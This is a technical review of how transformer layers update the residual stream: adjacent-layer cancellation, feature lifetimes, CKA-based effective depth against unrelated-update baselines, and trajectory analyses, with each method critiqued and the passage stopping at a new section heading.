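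*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a model of a digit-placement puzzle in which some attention heads lower the output scores of digits already present in the relevant rows or columns. This effect on the output scores doesn't show that the heads remove something the previous layer wrote.

A layer might instead **clear content that is no longer needed**. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer transformer with a stream of width 512. They tracked the output b of one attention head in the first layer with the projection ratio

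(a · b) / ‖b‖²

where a is the current state. A ratio of 1 means that b is fully present, and 0 means that nothing remains along its direction. The ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer. Six of the eight attention heads in the third layer then removed about 91% of the output. When Janiak and colleagues hid the first head's output from the value inputs of these six heads, the ratio after attention in the third layer was 0.91 instead of 0.12.

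In this case, the content lasted through a whole layer before other heads removed it. In Patrawala and colleagues' models, removal happens mainly in the next layer, which leaves little time to use the content. They find this puzzling because deletion to free space could happen at any later layer.

Some content, however, is needed for only one step. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) studies small transformers trained to sort. In 17 of them, deleting the first attention output after the first MLP had read it left at least 98.5% of the answers unchanged. This intervention shows that the content was no longer needed, but not that a model would remove it on its own.

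The next layer could also be **correcting overshoot**. Suppose one coordinate of the stream is 4 and its ideal value is 10. One layer adds 8, bringing it to 12, and the next subtracts 2. Both steps can improve the prediction because each brings the coordinate closer to 10. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that updates point in a direction that lowers prediction error at least 95% of the time. That is compatible with overshoot because a step in such a direction can still be too long.

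Patrawala and colleagues consider whether layers overshoot because normalisation removes the stream's length from their input. Without that information, a layer might write too much relative to the stream. This can't be the whole explanation for the opposition between layers, because it also occurs in OLMo 2, which does not normalise the input to attention and the MLP, and in Gemma 2, which normalises their outputs as well as their inputs. Layers could still overshoot for other reasons.

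The experiment that removed the earlier update gives some support for overshoot. If the first layer in the example adds nothing, a second layer that always moves the coordinate to 10 will add 6 instead of subtracting. A layer that only rejects or clears content would add nothing. Janiak and colleagues saw this in their four-layer model, where the erasing heads wrote almost nothing along the first head's direction once they could no longer read its output.

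More than one explanation could be right, perhaps in different directions of the same update. Three experiments would help to separate them:

| Explanation | Without the earlier update | With only the context changed | With the removal blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting wrong candidates | The next layer has nothing to remove | The first layer writes similar candidates, but the next removes different ones | Specific wrong answers become more likely |
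| Clearing used content | The next layer has nothing to remove | The same kind of content disappears, whichever answer is right | Leftover content interferes with later layers |
| Correcting overshoot | The next layer supplies some of the missing content | The amount removed depends on how far the first layer overshot | The intended content stays too strong |

For the second experiment, researchers could look for contexts that change which candidate is right but barely change the first layer's update. To establish clearing, they would also need to show that some component uses the content before it disappears.

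### How long features last

Cosines between whole updates can't show which features survive. Sparse autoencoders can help because each direction they learn can serve as a candidate feature. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single autoencoder on the states from all layers of a model, so the same feature could be active at any depth. They worked mainly with Pythia models.

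For a single token, many features were active at only one layer, although the researchers had expected a feature to switch on at one layer and stay active. Over 10 million tokens, the same features were active at several layers, because the layer varied from token to token. The variance in layer number was about 100 times larger across tokens than for one token. In larger models, features were active at more layers, and the states at neighbouring layers were more similar.

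These results suggest that many features are short-lived, but the autoencoder may exaggerate this. It keeps only the 32 strongest features in each state, so a feature that no layer has removed can still drop out of its output when others grow stronger. Pythia was also not among the seven families Patrawala and colleagues tested, so the short lifetimes can't be attributed to corrections by the next layer.

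Other features seem to last longer. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) matched features from separate autoencoders at layers 5 and 6 and compared their automatically generated descriptions. Pairs with very similar directions had an average description similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.16 for weakly matched pairs. Most of the strongly matched features represented individual tokens, especially names such as "Scott". A token's identity may therefore persist while other content changes, although comparing two layers can't show how long it lasts.

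Matching features by direction can miss connections between them. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a feature already in the stream and a feature written by an MLP jointly affect a feature in the resulting state. They removed the MLP feature and called the effect strong if the resulting feature changed by at least two of its own standard deviations.

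One study found 38,125 strong effects between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia 160M, each involving two earlier features and one resulting feature. In 88% of them, neither earlier feature had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the resulting one. In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, the share was 54%. A direction can therefore fade while its information continues to influence later features in another form, so a negative cosine between updates doesn't show that the information is gone.

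### Consequences for interpreting and steering models

A sparse autoencoder trained at one layer can't distinguish lasting content from content that the next layer will remove. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why many features seem poorly related to the text that activates them. In an earlier study they cite, a language model rated more than half of active features as irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text. Inaccurate feature descriptions could produce the same result. Researchers could test the proposed explanation by checking whether the next layer cancels poorly matching features more often than other features.

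Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a feature's direction to the stream. Patrawala and colleagues cite work in which this required up to ten times the feature's highest normal strength, and suggest that the next layer may cancel part of the addition. They propose steering along directions that the next layer leaves unchanged. If the layer cancelled only a fifth of the addition, making the addition 25% larger would compensate, but along a direction with an eigenvalue near −1, a larger addition would achieve little until the layer's response weakened.

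Large steering strengths may have causes other than next-layer cancellation. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) say they need large strengths because they steer with only a few features, eight for Gemma 2 9B. Varying the number of features and the strength of next-layer cancellation separately could show how much each matters.

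Transcoders may handle corrections better than sparse autoencoders. Both use a small number of active features, but a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can learn that the layer subtracts a feature when that feature is present. A cross-layer transcoder can also represent one feature that adds a direction at layer l and subtracts it at layer l + 1. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this may be why transcoders have produced more interpretable features than sparse autoencoders, but they did not compare the two methods in models with and without corrections.

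Splitting the final score into one term per component can also give misleading results when a later layer removes what an earlier one wrote. Janiak and colleagues chose four prompts for which this method showed their first-layer head favouring the model's top answer. When they gave the head unrelated text instead, its measured contribution stayed about the same. The head was not using the prompt to choose the answer, and the third layer removed most of what the head wrote before it reached the output.

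## How similar the states at different depths are, and how much of that addition alone explains

Adjacent layers often partly undo each other, but the states before and after a layer are usually very similar. Ye and colleagues compared states at different depths of Gemma 3 1B on 1,000 stretches of web text, each 1,024 tokens long. Neighbouring states had high cosine similarities, which fell as the number of layers between the states grew.

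Some researchers take high similarity as a sign that a layer does little. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) classifies some late layers as "idle" because the cosine between adjacent states exceeds 0.95. Addition alone could produce a cosine this high, just as it could produce Sun and colleagues' angular distances. In the orthogonal-update baseline, the cosine exceeds 0.95 from layer 11 onward.

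### Nearly linear steps between layers

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, asked how well a single matrix can turn the states at one layer into the states at the next. Let X and Y hold the states at the two layers, one row per token. After subtracting each column's mean and scaling both tables to length 1, their score is

linearity = 1 − min_A ‖XA − Y‖²

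where A can be any d × d matrix. A score of 1 means that some matrix predicts the next states perfectly. The GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM models they tested scored about 0.99.

Much of this linearity follows from the skip connection. The matrix can copy the old state, so its only errors come from the update. If the update varies r times as much across tokens as the state does, and no linear map predicts any part of it, the score is 1/(1 + r²), which is 0.99 for r = 0.1. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the old state and scored the updates alone, linearity dropped considerably. They attribute the high original scores partly to the small size of the updates.

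They also trained small models with a penalty for low cosine similarity between adjacent states, and the updates became less linear even as the states became more alike. The 650-million-parameter model's average on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 43.3 to 46.1. In ordinary pretraining, the linearity of the full states gradually fell in every model they examined.

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, left out the carried-over state from the start. He fitted a linear map from each MLP's input to its output in three 12-layer models, then measured how much of the output's variance the map explained on new tokens. In GPT-2 the share was 99.6% for the third MLP and 22% for the ninth. Pythia 160M has the same width and activation function, but its second MLP scored 45%, against 95% in GPT-2. Architecture alone therefore doesn't determine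 how linear an MLP is. (The measure gives most weight to the outputs that vary most, so a few outlier features can dominate it.)

Even a good linear fit may hold only for the inputs a layer normally receives. According to *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), replacing the last block of Mistral 7B with a linear map raised perplexity by only 1.71. Replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151, partly because each replacement changed the inputs to later blocks.

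### CKA, or how two layers arrange the same texts

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers over a whole set of texts, whereas cosine similarity compares two states of one text. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) starts with a table for each layer that lists the dot product between the layer's states for every pair of inputs. Two layers count as similar if their tables are similar.

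Let X and Y hold two layers' states, one row per text, with each column's mean subtracted. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This equals the cosine between the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ, with each table treated as one long list of numbers.

Suppose that layer 1 records only the language of four texts, and layer 2 adds their topic. Layer 2 can write the topic in a new direction or in the direction that already holds the language:

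| Text | After layer 1 | After layer 2, new direction | After layer 2, same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, sport | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| English, politics | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| French, sport | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| French, politics | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) |

The dot-product table after layer 1 has sixteen entries of 1 or −1, so its length is 4. If layer 2 writes in a new direction, the table after layer 2 has eight entries of 2 or −2 and eight zeros, so its length is 5.66. The dot product of the two tables is 16, so CKA is 16/(4 × 5.66) = 0.71. If layer 2 writes in the same direction as layer 1, CKA is only 0.5, because two different texts now have the same state.

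CKA ignores rotation, reflection and overall scale. For example, multiplying every state by −1 leaves the dot products between states unchanged, so the CKA between the original and negated states is 1. Ignoring these differences is useful for comparing separately trained networks, whose coordinates don't correspond. Within a single residual network, the skip connection gives the layers a common set of coordinates. In *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024), CKA tracked cosine similarity well in a nine-layer digit-recognition network with skip connections, but not in one without them.

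Small updates barely lower CKA. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives that, for a small update, the drop scales with the square of the update's size. If an unrelated update varies in the same directions as the state but only a tenth as much, CKA is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) shows that scores are also too high when there are few texts and many dimensions. For n unrelated states spread evenly over d dimensions, CKA is roughly d/(n + d) instead of 0. A corrected estimator removes this bias.

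### Effective depth and its baseline

Gahtan and colleagues used CKA to ask how many distinguishable states a model passes through. They ran 10,000 passages of educational web text, each up to 512 tokens, through sixteen language models. For each passage, they averaged each layer's states over all tokens. They then computed CKA between every pair of layers, leaving out the embedding.

If ρ(k) is the average CKA between layers at lag k, their effective depth is

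D = L / (1 + 2 Σ_k (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

with k running from 1 to L − 1. D equals L if all the layers have a CKA of 0 with one another, and 1 if they all have a CKA of 1. (Hu and colleagues use the term "effective depth" differently, for measures based on cosines with the stream and on the logit lens.)

D is 1 divided by the average CKA over all L² ordered pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. If D is 2, the average CKA is 0.5. This follows from the formula because there are L − k pairs of layers at lag k, so (1 − k/L)ρ(k) is the sum of their CKA scores divided by L.

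To see what addition alone produces, suppose that the stream starts at zero and every update has the same covariance matrix C over texts. Suppose also that the updates are unrelated, meaning that no linear function of one layer's update helps predict another's. Covariances of unrelated vectors add, so state i has covariance iC and state j has covariance jC. If i is smaller than j, the later updates are unrelated to state i, so the covariance between the two states is also iC. Therefore

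CKA(h_i, h_j) = ‖iC‖² / (‖iC‖ · ‖jC‖) = i/j

For a given j, the scores with all earlier states add up to (1 + 2 + … + (j − 1))/j = (j − 1)/2. Summing over j from 2 to L gives L(L − 1)/4. The formula for D divides this sum by L, doubles it and adds 1:

1 + (L − 1)/2 = (L + 1)/2

So D = 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 for any number of layers.

With four layers, the scores at lag 1 are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which average 0.639. At lag 2 they are 1/3 and 1/2, which average 0.417, and at lag 3 the only score is 1/4. The weighted sum is 0.75 × 0.639 + 0.5 × 0.417 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.75. The denominator is therefore 2.5, and D = 4/2.5 = 1.6, which matches the short formula.

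#### Unrelated is not the same as perpendicular

Gahtan and colleagues call this the orthogonal-update reference. Here "orthogonal" describes how updates vary across texts, whereas in the earlier vector baseline it describes the angle between two updates for one text. Updates that are orthogonal in that earlier sense can give much lower values of D.

CKA is √(i/j) instead of i/j if each layer writes unrelated information into its own directions, perpendicular to those of every other layer. This is the new-direction version of the language example. With 32 layers, D falls from 1.94 to 1.46, about 25% below the baseline, even though the updates are still unrelated. A real stream has too few dimensions for every layer to do this fully. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of an update's variance lies in 500 to 800 directions, so layers that each used new ones would fill the stream after five to eight layers.

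Suppose that every layer writes the same number x, each time along a new axis. The states are then (x, 0, 0), (x, x, 0) and (x, x, x). The updates are perpendicular for every text, but all the states arrange the texts in the same way, so every CKA score is 1 and D is also 1. A value below the baseline can therefore occur when layers repeat information, even if their updates point in different directions.

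### Sixteen trained models

Fifteen of the sixteen models fell below the baseline:

| Models | Layers | D | Compared with 2L/(L + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M to 1.4B (five models) | 6–24 | 1.23–1.46 | 23–28% below |
| OLMo 2, 1B to 13B (three models) | 16–40 | 1.12–1.18 | 40–41% below |
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8B to 27B (five models) | 24–64 | 1.08–1.34 | 32–44% below |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.47 | 24% below |
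| Mistral 7B | 32 | 1.54 | 21% below |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 2.30 | 18% above |

In OLMo 2 7B, the average CKA over all pairs of layers is about 0.87, compared with 0.52 in the baseline. Sampling bias doesn't explain the low values of D, because D divided by L changed by at most 0.002 when Gahtan and colleagues repeated the measurement for seven models with the corrected estimator.

#### References matched to each model

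Real updates differ in size, so Gahtan and colleagues also calculated references that keep each model's measured update sizes. One of these treats the updates as unrelated. Another includes the embedding and keeps the measured average CKA between updates at each lag. Their results imply the following values:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured D | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
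| Equal, unrelated updates | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Measured sizes, unrelated updates | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Measured sizes and update similarities | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Keeping the measured update sizes makes the gap larger in most models, because updates tend to grow with depth and a late state then consists mostly of recent updates. All sixteen models, including Gemma, fall 17% to 77% below this reference. Adding the embedding hardly changes this, so unequal update sizes and the persistent embedding can't explain why the states are so similar.

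When the reference also keeps the similarity between updates, every model's D is 3% to 89% larger than predicted. Gahtan and colleagues conclude that correlated updates largely explain why D is below the earlier baseline, which leaves out this similarity.

Correlated updates are enough to lower D, but this reference lowers it too far. It predicts values between about 1.0 and 1.2 for all sixteen models, so it can't explain why Llama and OLMo differ. The references also reduce each update's covariance to a single size, so they can't distinguish repeated information from unrelated information written in different directions, which also lowers D.

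### Random weights and training checkpoints

Untrained networks also fall below the baseline. In nine architectures with random weights, D was between about 1.1 and 1.5. A random layer tends to give similar updates to texts with similar states, so updates from different random layers can point in unrelated directions and still have a high CKA because they arrange the texts similarly. A value below the baseline is therefore not, by itself, evidence of learning.

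Gahtan and colleagues emphasise that training changes D/L by no more than 0.018, but dividing by L, the number of layers, makes the change look smaller than it is. In Llama 3.1 8B, D rises from about 1.1 with random weights to 1.5 after training. In Qwen 3.5 4B it falls from 1.5 to 1.1, while in OLMo 2 7B it stays at about 1.2. The changes in Llama and Qwen are large for a measure whose baseline is below 2. In all seven architectures tested with five random initialisations each, the trained value was outside the random range.

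In OLMo 2 13B, D stayed 40% to 43% below the baseline from initialisation through 5 trillion tokens of training, and in the smaller OLMo 2 models it stayed near 40% below at every checkpoint measured. In Pythia 1.4B, training made the states more distinct, and the gap shrank from about 44% after 2 billion tokens to 26% after 300 billion. D can stay the same even when what the layers compute changes a lot.

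### Gemma and the long state at position 0

The first token's very long state could distort these results because each passage's average includes it. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) shows that when a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance at both layers, CKA depends only on the inputs' positions along that direction at each layer.

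Even a first-token state that is identical in every passage could have this effect. Averaging divides it by the number of tokens, so its contribution varies with passage length. In layers where this state has an extremely large norm, the averages might therefore differ mainly by passage length, while in other layers they differ by content. This would lower CKA between the two kinds of layer and raise D.

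Gahtan and colleagues tried four controls. They used only the token at position 1, scaled every token's state to length 1 before averaging, removed the strongest direction from each layer, or removed the three strongest. In their main comparison, these controls moved Gemma 3 12B from about 17% above the baseline to between 27% and 42% below it. Llama 3.1 8B went from 24% to about 41% below the baseline when they scaled the token states or used only position 1.

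All sixteen models were below the baseline after token scaling or the removal of the strongest direction. The six-layer Pythia 70M was slightly above it when only position 1 was used. The position 1 control is the least informative about long texts, because a token there can draw only on itself and one earlier token. Token scaling is more convincing because it keeps the whole passage.

Other Gemma models are also exceptions. Without controls, Gemma 3 27B is 8% above the baseline and Gemma 3 4B is only 2% below. Gemma normalises the outputs of attention and the MLP, and the queries and keys inside attention. Removing the output normalisation from the trained models pushed all three sizes almost 50% below the baseline. Removing only the query and key normalisation moved them much further above the baseline.

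Those changes disrupt a trained network, so they don't show what caused the pattern during training. An untrained Gemma 3 4B was 44% below the baseline, and a 270-million-parameter version stayed about 41% below after a short training run. The architecture alone therefore doesn't produce the exception.

### Weakening the carried-over state

To test the role of the skip connection, Gahtan and colleagues trained 12-layer models to predict characters in Shakespeare. They multiplied the carried-over state by a factor γ before each addition:

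h ← γh + Attention(Norm(h))

h ← γh + MLP(Norm(h))

An ordinary transformer has γ = 1. The results after 5,000 training steps, averaged over two or three runs, were:

| γ | Validation loss | D | CKA of adjacent states | Relative update size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.46 | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 1.76 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 3.35 | 1.49 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 3.35 | 3.22 | 0.52 | 1.25 |

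The high loss at γ = 1 is misleading because the model learned well before it overfitted, reaching its best loss of 1.56 after 1,500 steps. The models with γ at 0.5 or 0.25 never did better than guessing from overall character frequencies.

Gahtan and colleagues conclude that the carried-over state contributes to low D, and that raising D can conflict with stable training. The large reductions in γ support the first conclusion, because they raised D from initialisation onward, before training could have failed. But where D differed clearly from the ordinary model's, the network had learned almost nothing, so its final states are weak evidence about a working model.

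At γ = 0.75, each layer multiplies the old state by 0.75 twice, which leaves 56% of it. If the updates had been unrelated to the state, and the state's size and spread had stayed steady, adjacent states would have had a CKA of about 0.56², or 0.32. The measured value was 0.95, so direct copying through the skip connection can't account for all of the similarity. In this small model, the layers' updates must also have largely preserved the existing arrangement of texts.

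### How opposed updates can count as correlated

Gahtan and colleagues also computed CKA between the updates themselves. Adjacent updates averaged between 0.60 and 0.85 in six models, including 0.81 in Llama 3.1 8B. But Patrawala and colleagues found that adjacent updates in the same Llama model tend to point partly against each other.

Both findings can be true because CKA ignores sign. If one layer adds u and the next adds −0.2u, the cosine between the updates is −1 but their CKA is 1. A more realistic second update might be

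−0.2u + 0.98u′

where u′ is a copy of u written in new, perpendicular directions. This update is as long as u and has a cosine of −0.2 with it. It also leaves every dot product between texts unchanged, so CKA is still 1. Changing −0.2 to +0.2 would make no difference to the score. "Correlated" here means that two layers' updates distinguish the texts in similar ways, whether the second update reinforces the first or opposes it.

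*Closed Gates Leak* (2026) proposes a mechanism that could produce such reversed copies. In gated MLPs, a closed gate still lets through slightly negative values, so a neuron that strengthens a direction when its gate is open weakens it a little when the gate is closed. Between 62% and 83% of the gates are closed at a given token. The mechanism could also explain why updates oppose the stream in layers with many strengthening neurons. An MLP weakens the previous layer's update at the same token less than it weakens that layer's update from a different token, which is evidence against the idea that it selectively weakens wrong candidates.

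The two measurements also differ because Patrawala and colleagues compare updates at individual tokens, while Gahtan and colleagues first average the updates over a passage. In a passage of 512 tokens, the dot product of two averaged updates combines 512 pairs from the same token with more than 260,000 pairs from different tokens. Since the opposition is mostly specific to each token, averaging can almost hide it.

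Some of the similarity between updates could come from sampling bias, because the check with the corrected estimator covered only the states. Residual networks also don't always produce highly similar updates. In the image networks studied in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021), neighbouring states were similar after each addition, but the outputs the blocks added were largely dissimilar.

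### Why low effective depth does not mean unused layers

In the baseline, 32 layers contribute equally and independently, yet D is only 1.94. A D of 1.5 in a 32-layer model therefore doesn't mean that only one or two layers contribute. Gahtan and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that trained models waste most of their depth.

CKA also mostly reflects the directions in which states vary most. If layer 2 in the language example writes the topic in a new direction at a tenth of the original strength, CKA between the two layers is above 0.9999. But the state contains the topic only after layer 2, so layer 2 is essential if the answer depends on the topic.

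Skipping layers confirms that D is a poor guide to which ones matter. Gahtan and colleagues skipped two layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which had a perplexity of 4.6 with all its layers. Perplexity rose to 662 when they chose the two layers by their effect on D, but only to 5.8 when they chose them by the cosine between adjacent states.

They also report that larger Qwen 3.5 models have lower D/L and higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.90 between the two. This is weak evidence that similar states help, because it comes from five models that also differ in size. D itself rises from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.34 in the largest, so the negative correlation depends on dividing by the number of layers.

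A better test is whether adding similar layers improves prediction. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) found that most middle layers of Pythia models turn the state by similarly small angles. The angle per layer is roughly inversely proportional to the model's total number of layers.

Liu and colleagues then fitted a formula for the loss, with separate terms for width, depth and training data, to about 200 language models. The depth term fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers (the estimated exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3), so doubling the depth would roughly halve that part of the loss. They suggest that similar layers help by averaging out one another's errors. The fit doesn't establish that mechanism, but it is some evidence that extra layers can be useful even when each one barely changes the state.

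## Depth treated as time: trajectories, flows and the spread of small changes

Neighbouring states are so similar that it is natural to picture them as points along a path, with layer number as time. The path has a speed and a curvature, and it may contain loops. Adding unrelated updates would also produce a path, so these properties are informative only where they differ from those of such a path.

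### Time along the layers and time along the text

A transformer's states form a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each token. Layer time runs along a column, following one token's state from h_0 to h_L. Token time runs along a row, across the states of different tokens at the same layer. If layer 11 detects that a text is in French and adds this information to every token's state, the information appears in one step of layer time but may stay constant for a thousand steps of token time.

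In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) treat token position as time and average the dot product of standardised states a given number of tokens apart. In Gemma 2 9B, this autocorrelation falls more slowly with distance in deeper layers. Removing sparse-autoencoder features that stay active over many tokens lowers the autocorrelation. In one layer of the smaller Gemma 2 2B, about 31 directions hold most of the slowly changing content. Shuffling the tokens within each document cuts the persistence of the slowest directions there from about 17 tokens to 1.

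These results come from comparing tokens within a layer. Repeating the comparison at every layer still doesn't show whether one token's state moves smoothly from layer to layer.

### Single coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B

*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) takes its view of layers as time steps from neuroscience, where researchers study how the joint activity of many neurons changes over time. Fernando and Guitchounts ran 1,000 short Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B and saved the last token's state before each attention sublayer and each MLP. The model's 32 layers give 64 snapshots per passage, each with 4,096 coordinates.

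For each coordinate, Fernando and Guitchounts computed the correlation across passages between one snapshot and the next. Correlations started above 0.8 and rose with depth. They find this continuity unexpected because the stream has no privileged basis. Rotating all the axes and adjusting the weights to match would give the same outputs, so no coordinate has to keep a fixed meaning.

But the skip connection carries every coordinate forward, whichever axes one chooses. Let x be a coordinate's value in one snapshot and δ the amount added to it. If δ is uncorrelated with x across passages and its standard deviation is r times that of x, the correlation between x and x + δ is

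1 / √(1 + r²)

The formula holds along any direction in the stream. A correlation of 0.8 is consistent with an update that varies 75% as much as the state. If updates are unrelated and equal in size, the correlation between snapshots i and j is √(i/j), the same as the cosine in the orthogonal-update baseline. The correlation between adjacent snapshots then rises from 0.82 for snapshots 2 and 3 to 0.99 for the last two. Adding unrelated updates would therefore produce both the high correlations and their rise with depth.

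#### Speed and mutual information

Fernando and Guitchounts define speed as the length of the vector added between successive snapshots of the stream. Speed is fairly constant in the early layers and rises most steeply in the last third of the network. The cosine similarity between successive snapshots also rises, so the stream's direction changes less with each step. This change in direction matters more to the next layer than the distance moved, because the layer receives a normalised copy of the stream.

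Fernando and Guitchounts also report that mutual information, which measures any statistical dependence, drops sharply between successive snapshots in the early layers while correlations rise. For two variables with a joint normal distribution and correlation ρ, mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), so the two should rise together. The opposite trend could reveal nonlinear structure, as they suggest, but it could also come from how they estimate mutual information. Their formula sums probability densities without multiplying each by the area it covers. If their code does the same, the estimate can fall just because the values spread out, and activations did grow as mutual information dropped.

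#### Turns that a random walk also makes

Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change from snapshot to snapshot and counted how many full turns the path made. The average was 10.74, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layer order. They describe the loops as resembling unstable periodic orbits.

A random walk makes almost the same number of turns. Let δ_l be the amount added to a coordinate at step l. If the rate of change is the average of the increments before and after a snapshot, which is the usual method, the arrow between two neighbouring points in the plot is

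(δ_(l+1), (δ_(l+2) − δ_l)/2)

and the next arrow is

(δ_(l+2), (δ_(l+3) − δ_(l+1))/2)

A positive δ_(l+2) tilts one arrow up and the next to the right. A positive δ_(l+1) tilts one arrow to the right and the next down. So the path tends to turn clockwise even if the increments are unrelated. For independent, normally distributed increments of equal spread, the average turn is 90°/√2, or about 64 degrees. The 62 turns among 64 snapshots add up to about 11 full circles.

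Shuffling the points after summing the updates also removes the turns from a random walk, so comparing the count with the shuffled control can't distinguish an orbit from a sum of unrelated updates.

A random walk could also explain the curved paths that Fernando and Guitchounts saw when they reduced the states to two dimensions with a small neural network and with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. A long random walk in a high-dimensional space traces a parabola in its first two principal components, which capture about 76% of its variance. A smooth, low-dimensional arc is therefore weak evidence of an organised flow.

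#### Moving the state off its path

Changing a state and observing what later layers do is a stronger test, because it shows whether the updates depend on where the state is. Fernando and Guitchounts replaced the state from one prompt with points from a grid in the plane of the first two principal components, then recorded how each displaced state moved over the next 12 half-layer steps.

Many displaced states moved back toward the original path. If the updates didn't depend on the state, every displaced path would run parallel to the original. The results section reports the best recovery after changes at layers 7, 15 and 23 and very variable paths after changes at layer 0, but the abstract and discussion place the self-correction in the lower layers. The displaced states had still not rejoined the original path by the last layer.

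The replacement also removed almost everything specific to the prompt, since each new state contained only the overall average and two components. Later attention could restore some of this information from other tokens if their states were intact. That would be a real response to the change, but it would not require a general tendency to correct small errors. A comparison with random weights would show how much of the return comes from training.

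### Curvature, wavelets and dynamic modes

In *Curved Inference*, Manson (2025) measured how sharply the residual stream's path bends across layers in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. He used 20 sets of short prompts in which he varied the emotional, moral or other emphasis by changing a few words, for example replacing "repeatedly" with "desperately". His distance measure gives more weight to movements that change the scores of possible next tokens.

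In Llama, strongly positive wording changed the curvature by 0.0085 on average and moderately positive wording by 0.0063, a statistically significant difference. Strongly and moderately negative wording showed no clear difference in Llama. In Gemma, there was no clear difference between strong and moderate wording, whether positive or negative.

Manson acknowledges that he did not test random weights or scrambled prompts. Unrelated updates would turn the path by about 90 degrees at every layer, so bending is expected by default and a nearly straight path would need more explanation. His formula gives a curvature of 2√2/s for successive updates of length s at right angles, so doubling the length of every update halves the curvature without changing any angle.

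This probably explains much of his finding that paths with more movement had lower curvature (a correlation of −0.89 in Llama), which he interprets as a possible trade-off between distance and reorientation. Scale also complicates his comparison of the models. Average curvature is about 2,000 times higher in Llama than in Gemma, but the prompts changed the amount of movement 400 to 600 times as much in Gemma, which suggests that Gemma's stream has a far larger scale.

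#### Patterns across several layers at once

*Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues, 2026) applies a wavelet transform across layers to see whether metaphors change the pattern of updates. The transform compares a signal at each point with short waves of different widths. The paper uses 25 pairs of sentences in which the same word appears once literally and once metaphorically, such as a weight crushing a box and news crushing someone's hopes.

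They projected each word's states onto the direction that best separated the average metaphorical update from the average literal one, which reduced the word's path to one number per layer. Their entropy measure is high when waves of many widths match this signal at a layer. Entropy was higher for metaphors over a continuous range of early to middle layers in all five models, from GPT-2 Small to a model with 20 billion parameters. The differences were small. In GPT-2 Medium, entropy was between 2.2 and 3.1, and the metaphorical and literal values differed only in the second decimal place.

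The location of the effect also depended on the chosen direction. For 200 pairs from natural text in GPT-2 Medium, the effect appeared at positions 0 to 4 with the original direction and at positions 5 to 10 with a direction fitted to the new pairs, even though the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

As a control, Chakrabarti and colleagues used ten pairs of literal sentences that differed in complexity and found no effect. But they reused the direction they had fitted to metaphors, and a fairer control would fit a new direction to the literal pairs in the same way. They also did not compare their results with random weights, shuffled layers or unrelated updates. The experiment suggests that the pattern of updates depends on the text, but it would also depend on the text if each layer made a separate contribution.

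#### One linear map for every layer

Dynamic mode decomposition fits a single matrix A that approximately maps each layer's state to the next, h_(l+1) ≈ A·h_l. The eigenvalues of A describe which patterns grow, shrink or oscillate. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that Jacobs and colleagues applied this method to averaged states of DINOv2-Giant, an image model. The eigenvalues lay inside the unit circle near the positive real axis, so the patterns shrank with little oscillation.

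A good fit alone would be weak evidence of such dynamics. If there are fewer states than dimensions and the states are linearly independent, some matrix maps each state exactly onto the next, even with the layers in shuffled order. Very similar neighbouring states also make eigenvalues near 1 more likely. Useful controls would be to test the fit's predictions on held-out texts and to repeat the analysis with shuffled layers and with unrelated updates. The description by Fernando and Guitchounts includes no such comparison.

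### Layers as steps of a differential equation

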